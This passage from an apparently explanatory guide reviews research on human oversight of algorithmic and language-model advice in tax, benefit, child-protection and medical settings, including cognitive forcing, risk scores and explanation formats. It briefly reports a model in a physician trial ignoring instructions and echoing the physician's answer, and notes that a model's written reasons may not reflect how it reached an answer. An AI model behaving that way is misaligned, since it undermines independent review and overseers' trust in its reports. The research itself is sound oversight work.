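In the actual data, the arrangement was on average about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, so an office whose software makes rare but very serious mistakes might prefer reviewers who stick to their own view. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining answers from earlier experiments, so they don't show how staff would behave if they knew that a colleague would settle any disagreement.

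### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is any design that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, so that the person has to think the case through. Clinicians used it before AI, for example with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It can also mean asking people to decide before they see the advice, making them wait for the advice, or showing it only when they ask.

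*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that made the idea popular in AI research. The researchers recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds. Another group had no AI.

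When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with cognitive forcing and 49% without any AI. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the damage from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ clearly.

But across all the pictures, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Because people did much better on the quarter of pictures where the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse on the rest. The averages imply that, with forcing, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical in general, as well as better at noticing errors.

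Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an organisation that chooses a workflow by asking staff which one they like may choose the one that catches the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy under wrong advice from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among people who scored low, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at just spotting the right ingredient.

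Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs worked especially badly for participants with a low need for cognition.

### Trials with clinicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing physicians an AI's diagnoses before and after they gave their own. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Of these, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and 43 wrote down their answers first. The system could then set out where the physician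 and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

Physicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they consulted it after working alone, and 85% when they saw its output first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher.

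This is not a strong case against asking for the physician's judgement first, because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the advice and the AI usually did better than the physicians. Anchoring on advice that good does little harm. The trial is evidence about how to get the most out of a good adviser, and much weaker evidence about how to catch a bad one. Even with this AI, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after physicians consulted it, and rose in 36%.

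The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, tended to follow them despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An office that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the model answer before it sees the inspector's answer.

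*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) describes a study in which an AI helped 48 physicians to classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. According to the summary in Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

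One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference may be partly chance because there were so few physicians, 38% of whom were still in training. The AI's failure was also more abrupt than most failures in practice, which should have made it easier to notice.

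In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult whenever they liked. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a green, amber or red light. The rating and light came from the average judgement of three language models from different families.

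Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects. The overall score combines cases with good and bad advice, so physicians could have gained by rejecting more bad advice, accepting more good advice, or both.

### Why forcing works in some tasks and not in others

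Cognitive forcing gives people more reason to think but no new evidence, so it should help most when they could have found the answer themselves but didn't try. This fits the meal experiment, where people without AI spotted the right ingredient about half the time, while people given wrong advice hardly ever did, although they had the ability.

The heart-sound task may have been different because, in the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw. Thinking harder may only have led a physician to another uncertain answer. Deciding first could then have made things worse, because a physician who made the same mistake as the AI would see the matching answer as confirmation. This is one possible reason the group that decided first scored lower, but testing it would require more participants.

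The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did add evidence. It showed physicians which recommendations to check more closely, so they did not have to be equally suspicious of all of them. However, the three checking models may make some of the same mistakes as the model they check. A wrong recommendation would then get a green light, giving the physician even less reason to question it.

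Asking inspectors for their judgement first therefore suits those who have information of their own. Inspectors who see only the software's data will gain little from guessing first, and an independent check that picks out doubtful flags would probably help them more.

### The form and label of the advice

The wording of advice can matter even when the facts stay the same. For example, the same system can be described as right 90% of the time or wrong 10% of the time. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared these two kinds of description in a medical task and found that emphasising the risk of error protected people from the AI's biases better than emphasising its accuracy. An office can make this change for almost no money, but a warning that appears on every screen may lose its effect.

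Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. To isolate the effect of the label, they told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four of five answers right and deserved an 8, or only one right and deserved a 2. The teachers saw a list of which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark before giving their own.

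When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. They ended up about 1.6 points from the fair mark with the AI label and about 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

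The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent. But the teachers answered questions about the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the human as more able in both versions. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with a higher degree and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. If these differences hold up, an organisation should be wary of assuming that its most technically confident staff make the best reviewers.

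Most of the error was unrelated to the label. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark were well over a point off, with the correct answers in front of them. Some of this may be anchoring on the suggested 5, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much. For an office, whether to show a suggested result at all may matter more than which source is named on the screen.

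If the same asymmetry exists in tax offices, inspectors would be slower to correct software that wrongly flags an honest taxpayer than software that wrongly clears a dishonest one. Nobody has tested this. Such an asymmetry would be a reason to check separately how well reviewers catch each kind of error.

### Signs of a poor workflow

A review time too short to read the file is an obvious warning sign. If a return takes four minutes to read and inspectors make most of their logged decisions within 30 seconds, they are approving the recommendation without checking the return. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each written case, even with an AI's help. Tax returns need their own standard, which the office can find by timing a few careful inspectors reviewing files without the software. The office should also compare review times for simple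 and complicated files, because inspectors who take equally long over both are probably not reading either.

The order of events in the log can also help show whether inspectors judge a case before seeing the advice. When a workflow asks for their judgement first, some may enter "no audit" every time just to unlock the suggestion. These inspectors in effect still see the advice before judging the case, but with an extra click.

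Workplace pressure can have the same result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. Spatola's own experiments suggest that the form of the advice contributes too, because people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers and later failed to notice even obvious errors. A workflow may therefore do well in a one-week pilot but badly six months later.

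Reviewers may also not know whether their corrections have any effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see what effect their feedback had. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about whether the work mattered. A manager can check for this problem by asking inspectors what happened after the last flag they rejected. If none of them can say, they cannot learn which of their overrides were right.

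## Choosing between fixed rules and learned predictions

An inspector who overrides software that applied a written rule can look up the rule to check whether the override was right. If the software predicted a risk, the inspector may have to wait months to see what happens, and even then one case proves little.

*The agency of algorithms* separates these two types by whether they settle a person's status or predict a risk. Agencies mostly automate status decisions in simple, routine work, and use predictions more where cases differ widely, as in sentencing and child protection.

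The two types usually differ in technique as well. Status software tends to apply rules that people wrote, while risk software applies a formula that a computer fitted to past cases. There are exceptions. An office can write a fraud checklist by hand, or train a model on old benefit decisions and let it decide new claims. For a caseworker who wants to check an output, it matters more how the system works than what it is for. (Advice written by a language model is a third type, with problems of its own.)

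### One claimant, two systems

Suppose a cleaner applies for housing benefit. Under the rule, a household qualifies if its average monthly income over the last three months was below 1,900 euros. She earned 1,700, 1,700 and 2,450 euros, and the last amount includes a holiday bonus of 750 euros. Her average is 1,950 euros, so the software rejects the claim.

A caseworker can check every step of this by comparing the three amounts with the payslips, redoing the average and reading the regulation. If the regulation excludes one-off payments, the programmers left out an exception, and the claimant qualifies with an average of 1,700 euros. The claimant could make the same argument without knowing anything about software. But if the regulation does count bonuses, the caseworker may understand why the result is harsh and still have no power to change it.

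Suppose the office also has a model that estimates the risk of overpaying a claimant. It learned from 50,000 earlier claims and uses 200 facts about each household. The cleaner gets a score of 16 out of 20. The office overpaid 14% of earlier claimants with that score.

The caseworker can check whether the model had the right address and number of children, but not whether 16 is the right score. Finding out whether the office overpaid the cleaner would not show whether the score was right, because 86% of earlier claimants with a 16 were paid correctly and 14% were not. The office can test the 14% figure only by following many claimants with the same score.

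The caseworker is free to approve the claim, ask for another payslip or visit the household, but the score is little help in choosing between them.

### Who makes the choices

The people who wrote the rule chose to average the cleaner's income over three months. If they had chosen twelve, and she had earned 1,700 euros in each of the other months, the same bonus would have raised her average to only about 1,763 euros and she would have qualified. They therefore decided her claim, as the designers did in the Dutch student grant system. Caseworkers who see the consequences every week have no say in the rule. Such choices can do great damage, as an averaging rule did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

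The advantage of a fixed rule is that the choice is written down, so a claimant, a journalist or a court can find and challenge it. Once the office corrects the rule, the corrected version applies to every later claim.

People still choose what a learned model predicts and which data it uses. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a tool that predicts whether a child protection agency in Colorado will remove a child from home within two years. The developers chose removal because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. But removal records what the agency did, which may differ from what happened to the child.

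The computer then works out which facts matter and how much. In the benefit office, perhaps two changes of address in a year raise a claimant's score, although nobody decided that they should. *The agency of algorithms* describes this as a shift of discretion from the designers to the algorithm. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on self-learning algorithms in public administration, describes a further loss, because such systems have to sort ambiguous facts into categories before they can use them. A model may need a yes or a no on whether the children's father lives with them, where a caseworker could write that he "stays there on and off".

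Affected people may care less about the type of model than these differences suggest. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave 223 people scenarios in which a city used either a rule-based or a probabilistic model to search for illegal holiday rentals. The type of model had no clear overall effect on how much integrity participants saw in the decision-maker, but they judged the decision-maker more favourably when a human took part. However, these participants only imagined a decision, and someone writing a real appeal may value a rule they can read.

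### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell describes three kinds of obstacle to transparency: secrecy, code that most people cannot read, and calculations so complex that even a specialist with full access cannot explain them in meaningful terms.

Secrecy and unreadable code can make fixed rules opaque too. The benefit office could refuse to say how it averages income, or publish the method only as a thousand lines of code. The last kind of opacity comes from machine learning, though some learned models are simple enough to avoid it.

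The Colorado tool is one of these. It uses a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A statistician could understand such a model, but the social workers received no explanation of why a score was high or low. The developers published the several hundred facts they considered for the model, but under an agreement with the county they do not disclose which ones it uses. Most of this opacity therefore comes from policy, and the county and the developers could end it by changing their agreement.

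### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. These models have a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of conditions or a few points to add up. Rudin prefers using them to the common practice of adding an explanation to a model that nobody can read.

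Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. A computer learned these rules from data, but a judge can read them like fixed rules.

Users can easily see what a list of three rules leaves out, but they may miss a gap in a model like COMPAS. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

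A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, as Rudin supposes, and the mistakes are independent, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two entries.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models predict less accurately on tabular data with meaningful columns, such as ages, amounts and numbers of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on the same data. The team gained more from studying the results to find and correct faults in the data, which was easier with a model they could understand.

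Rudin's evidence is strongest for the kinds of data she worked with. Reoffending may be hard to predict from any record, in which case a complex model could add little. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks do much better on images. The same is true of free text, since three rules about age and past crimes cannot use a caller's description of how a child was hurt. Small differences in accuracy can also matter, since one percentage point affects 10,000 people at an agency that handles a million cases. An office can find out which kind of model predicts better for its own work by building both and comparing them on cases that were not used to build either.

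### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, that tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the model. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Half of each group could see how much weight the model gave to each fact. All participants saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

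People who saw the model that used two facts and showed its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the model that used eight facts and hid its weights. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made its price far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than participants who could not, even though they only had to ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth $350,000. The result was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

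This probably happened because the weights gave people too much to look at. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they estimated all the prices before seeing it. These results add to the evidence for two remedies that helped in some of the trials described earlier, a warning on doubtful cases and an independent first judgement.

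These results do not refute Rudin, whose argument is largely about finding faults in a model and knowing what it leaves out. An auditor with a week to examine the apartment model would probably ask about the third bathroom, and a professional valuer might too. But an organisation should not assume that caseworkers will notice a mistake just because they can see the formula.

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) instead split each prediction into its parts. About 230 people in the US, most of whom worked or hoped to work in management or sales, reviewed forecasts of food sales at Walmart. The forecast for Memorial Day started with the general sales level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a total of about 70.

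One group saw only the totals and changed 86% of the forecasts. A group that also saw the parts changed 78%, and its changes were smaller on average. A third group, which could edit the parts, changed only 62%, but its changes were often extreme. On average, all three groups made the forecasts slightly worse, with errors 5% to 8% larger than the model's and no clear difference between the groups. Participants were most satisfied with the version that showed only the totals.

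Participants had only the sales history, which the model had already used, and a bonus encouraged them to make changes anyway. The experiment therefore shows that showing people the parts of a prediction can discourage pointless changes. A shop manager who knows that roadworks will halve Monday's sales has information the model lacks, and might well make a better correction with the Monday effect on the screen. Researchers have to study people at work to see what such knowledge adds to a prediction.

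### A risk score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills did this in Colorado. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in one county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they choose about 30%. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services. A score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal from home within two years, and a score of 20 means 48%.

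The score does not reflect the current allegation. The workers knew this, and their training included examples of why they should not rely on the score alone. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse. The workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score mainly saved them from piecing together the family's history.

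The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams could see scores for only one group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The teams were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded the scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills measured the effects using hospital records from the whole state. This is a strength because the agency's own records of investigations and removals partly reflect the decisions under study. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen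 the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or more children with high scores. With the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards, although the evidence for this is weaker.

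The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. With the tool, they wrote more often about who else lived in the household and what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills think the workers spent less effort searching for the family's history and more using it to interpret the allegation. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where there was uncertainty in the notes. But the score may also have helped by reminding workers to consider the family's history, whatever the number was.

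The tool may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap disappeared when teams had the tool. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Whether the teams did better than the score alone is less certain. The law did not allow a trial in which the software decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the software, the teams with the tool seemed to do slightly better under realistic conditions, but the difference could be chance. Following the score would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did. The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can help experienced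 workers, but weaker evidence that their judgement improves on the score.

### Forecasts for employment caseworkers

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in which staff used predictions in an unintended way. The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. Its model used about 250 variables to predict how many days each person would need to find work. Caseworkers supplied some of the variables by rating things like motivation and self-confidence after the first meeting.

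The analysis covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers first recorded their own prediction for each job seeker, then saw the model's prediction for a random half of their cases.

When the model predicted that someone would find a job within 90 days, the caseworkers were more likely to hold a second meeting with them within a month, even though these people seemed to need help least. They did not do the same for people who were predicted to take longer, and they hardly changed their use of training programmes or sanctions. The people predicted to find work quickly then found it faster, with no sign that they had taken worse jobs.

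Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors can usually blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult case. But if the model predicted a quick return to work, a long spell looks like the caseworker's fault.

Their mathematical model shows why this would direct effort towards easy cases. Suppose a supervisor expects each person to find work within the predicted time, and the prediction is 80 days. A caseworker who expects the person to need 100 days has to shorten the search by 20% to avoid blame, which an extra meeting might achieve. A caseworker who expects 300 days would have to shorten it by 73%, which is probably hopeless. If the prediction is instead 300 days, the caseworker is under little pressure to do anything.

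This explanation fits the finding that extra meetings were most common when both the model and the caseworker expected a short search. Caseworkers did not simply prefer easy cases, because when they could not see the model's prediction, they did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. But the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so the explanation remains untested.

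The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own predictions. The model had performed much better on the data used to build it. A prediction can therefore change what staff do even when it contains almost no information, so a change in behaviour does not show that the tool works.

### What a score can add to judgement

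Staff in both experiments responded to the predictions, but not simply by directing more effort to the people with the highest predicted risk. Colorado's workers had important information that they knew the model lacked. In Fribourg, the model already included the caseworkers' assessments, so they had less to add. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this may not be why the results were different.

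In Colorado, children seem to have benefited from the tool even though teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Judging the tool by how often staff followed it would therefore have been misleading.

The people at highest risk do not always gain the most from help, which is a good reason not to act on risk alone. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have achieved little. In Fribourg, extra meetings seem to have helped people with good prospects, but caseworkers did not offer more meetings to the others, so the experiment cannot show who would have benefited most.

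Staff therefore need instructions on what a prediction is for. The Fribourg office could have stated that a long prediction called for an early second meeting. It could also have kept individual predictions out of performance reviews, which would have removed the pressure that Arni and Körtner describe.

### Which type suits which decision

If the law already states the conditions for a decision, fixed rules are usually the better choice. A model trained on past decisions would learn the mistakes in them, and it could not give a claimant a legal reason for a refusal. Rules are also easier to update. If the income limit rises on 1 January, a programmer can change one number and the software will apply the correct limit from the first claim. The Colorado model, by contrast, predicts an outcome over two years, so after a change in removal policy its developers would have to wait up to two years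 for the full results of the first new cases.

A learned prediction makes more sense than a fixed rule when nobody can state the conditions in advance, as with the signs that a child is in danger. But its patterns may stop holding, or may never have held outside the original data, as Fribourg shows. An office should test a model on its own recent cases before staff see any scores. If the data fit in a table, it should also try a short, readable model and use a more complex one only if the gain in accuracy justifies the added complexity.

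The choice also depends on how much relevant information staff have that the model lacks. Social workers who have just heard a caller's account can combine it with a score, more easily if the score has a narrow, familiar meaning such as "family history". A fixed rule would prevent them from using what they heard unless the people who wrote it had foreseen it. Staff who see only the data the model uses have much less to add.

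Finally, it matters who would notice a mistake. The cleaner has a motive to challenge a wrong refusal, and she can do so because she knows what she earned. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit is less likely to complain, so even with a clear rule the office has to check some approvals itself.

Mistaken predictions are harder to find. In Colorado, families the agency does not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. If a benefit office checks only claimants with high scores, it will find overpayments only among them, and the results will seem to confirm the model. *Soul of a new machine* warns about this kind of self-confirmation. To find the cases the model misses, the office also has to check a random sample of claimants with low scores.

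An office can use different types of algorithm for different tasks. It could decide the cleaner's entitlement by a published rule and use the risk score only to choose whose payslips to check first. If the score were wrong, she would receive an extra letter, but the office could still refuse her claim only under a rule that she can read and dispute.

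## Deciding whether and how the system explains its advice

Staff cannot check a machine-learning model's prediction against a written rule, so organisations often add an explanation to the advice, hoping that staff will notice when the advice is wrong. Whether staff notice depends largely on what the explanation contains.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose the tax office's software flags a return for undeclared rent. The screen could explain the flag in any of these ways:

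- An *account of the computation* describes how the system reached its output, such as "number of properties: +0.31; change of address: +0.12".
- A *supporting reason* makes the output plausible, such as "people who own a second flat often let it".
- *Checkable evidence* is information that the inspector can compare with another source, such as the land register entry for the second flat, with a link to it.

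If the flag were wrong because the software had confused the taxpayer with someone of the same name, the weights would look the same as for a correct flag, and it would still be true that people often let a second flat. The register entry would reveal the mistake because it shows a different date of birth.

With a fixed rule, one sentence can describe the computation, give the legal reason and let the claimant check the result, as in "Your average income was 1,950 euros and the limit is 1,900." With a learned prediction, the office has to decide which kind of explanation it needs. Developers and auditors need a description of the computation to find faults in a model, which is a large part of the argument for readable models. A claimant or a court needs a reason, because the office has to justify its decision. An inspector with a few minutes to review a file mainly needs something to check.

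### Why checking matters

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its main example, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze, and a person must decide whether to agree. If the AI answers only yes or no, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If it also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

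The check can show that the AI has not proved its answer, but not that the answer is wrong. If the AI's route crosses a wall, there may still be another route. Similarly, an inspector who sees that the register entry belongs to someone else knows that the flag is unsupported, but not whether the taxpayer has other undeclared income.

Fok and Weld tested their claim against 29 published results. In 21 of them, people given AI explanations failed to outperform the better of unaided people and the AI alone. In three more they outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, people given explanations also outperformed both, and these were the only results with explanations that Fok and Weld classed as checkable.

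The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations were checkable, when the results were already public. Tasks with checkable answers may also differ from the rest in other ways. Some of the 24 other explanations may have helped a little, because outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a stricter test than catching more errors.

Experiments from the same period suggest why checkable explanations work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Earlier research had found that people agreed with a wrong AI just as often when it gave an explanation as when it did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they gain from it. In their studies, over-reliance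 depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations could reduce it when checking them was easier than doing the task.

The same reasoning applies to a working day. Suppose an inspector has ten hours for 100 flags, ten of them wrong. If checking a flag means redoing the file, which takes 40 minutes, the inspector can check 15 and will find one or two of the mistakes on average. If the screen shows evidence that takes five minutes to check, the inspector can check all 100 and have over an hour and a half left for the doubtful ones. The inspector will still miss any mistake that this evidence cannot reveal.

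### Explanations for police officers

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers that tested explanations giving supporting reasons. The officers read up to three scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the suspects were escaping and the officers had to choose which of two locations to go to, and a mock AI recommended one.

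The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would fit their professional judgement. For the robbery, this was the location near the motorway, because such suspects usually escape in fast cars. Officers were randomly assigned to see the AI recommend either this location or the other one, with or without an explanation.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted their judgement, with or without an explanation. When it did not fit, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The effect of fit was clear (p = 0.003), but the effect of explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.33). Each extra point of trust raised the odds that officers followed a recommendation by roughly a quarter, though this estimate is very uncertain.

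Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers did not trust the AI blindly but showed confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits existing beliefs. Following advice more readily because it fits a prior belief or a stereotype is called selective adherence. But the officers did not dismiss the recommendations that didn't fit their beliefs, which also scored above the middle of the scale. Because neither location was correct, we cannot tell from the experiment whether officers were rejecting good or bad advice.

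The explanations also gave officers nothing to check. In the robbery, the AI recommended the less expected location "because the suspects cannot then flee into the neighboring town via this route". An officer who knows that robbers take the motorway has a better reason to choose the other location. A camera image of the getaway car might have changed the officer's mind, but the experiment did not test such evidence.

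If explanations had raised trust in every recommendation equally, officers would probably have followed more of the wrong ones too, so more trust would not have been a sign of success.

### Language models as a third type of algorithm

Peeters's typology did not account for language models, which generate text piece by piece using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. An office can use the same model to apply a rule, estimate a risk or summarise a file.

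Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. The models could help track a family's progress towards agreed goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. But they missed the developments that staff would most want help with, which take a social worker's training and judgement to recognise.

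A language model writes fluent reasons whether or not they describe how it reached its answer, which is the main difficulty for a reviewer. If an inspector asks why it flagged a return, the model generates new text that fits the question, and the inspector cannot tell whether that text matches what happened inside the model.

The advice can also change with the wording of the instructions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave GPT-4 the same 20 radiology cases with three different instructions. It got 15 right when asked for a diagnosis, 16 when asked to reason step by step, and 13 when asked for a ranked list of five possibilities, with only the first counted. With so few cases, the differences in accuracy could be chance, but the instruction changed the first diagnosis for at least some patients.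 The instructions are therefore part of the system's design, though the staff who use it may never see them.

Unlike a risk score, a language model can answer questions. A user who asks which page of the file supports a statement may get something to check, but one who asks whether the model is sure gets only more text. The model may also adapt to the person asking. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's supposedly independent analysis tended to follow the physician's answer.

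### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues have run two trials on how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. The first measured the harm caused by that advice, and the second, described earlier, tested warnings about doubtful advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first trial's design, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results.

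The trial involved 44 physicians with training in AI, who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the half who received recommendations without errors and 73.3% in the half who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points.

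The title attributes this loss to automation bias, but it could also be an effect of ordinary misinformation, since people make more mistakes when any source they consider useful gives them wrong facts. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because no group received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment with Greek teachers included such a comparison, and the AI label explained only a small part of the error.

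The dispute is partly about which definition of automation bias applies. The trial demonstrates the error, but not that excessive trust in a machine caused it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI might help physicians who trust the machine too much, but those who have no reason to doubt a plausible diagnosis need evidence against it.

The comparison group had error-free advice, so the 14-point difference includes whatever that group gained from good advice. Because no group worked unaided, the trial cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

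### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to those 20 cases to test which form of explanation works best. In their study, 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience diagnosed each case from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

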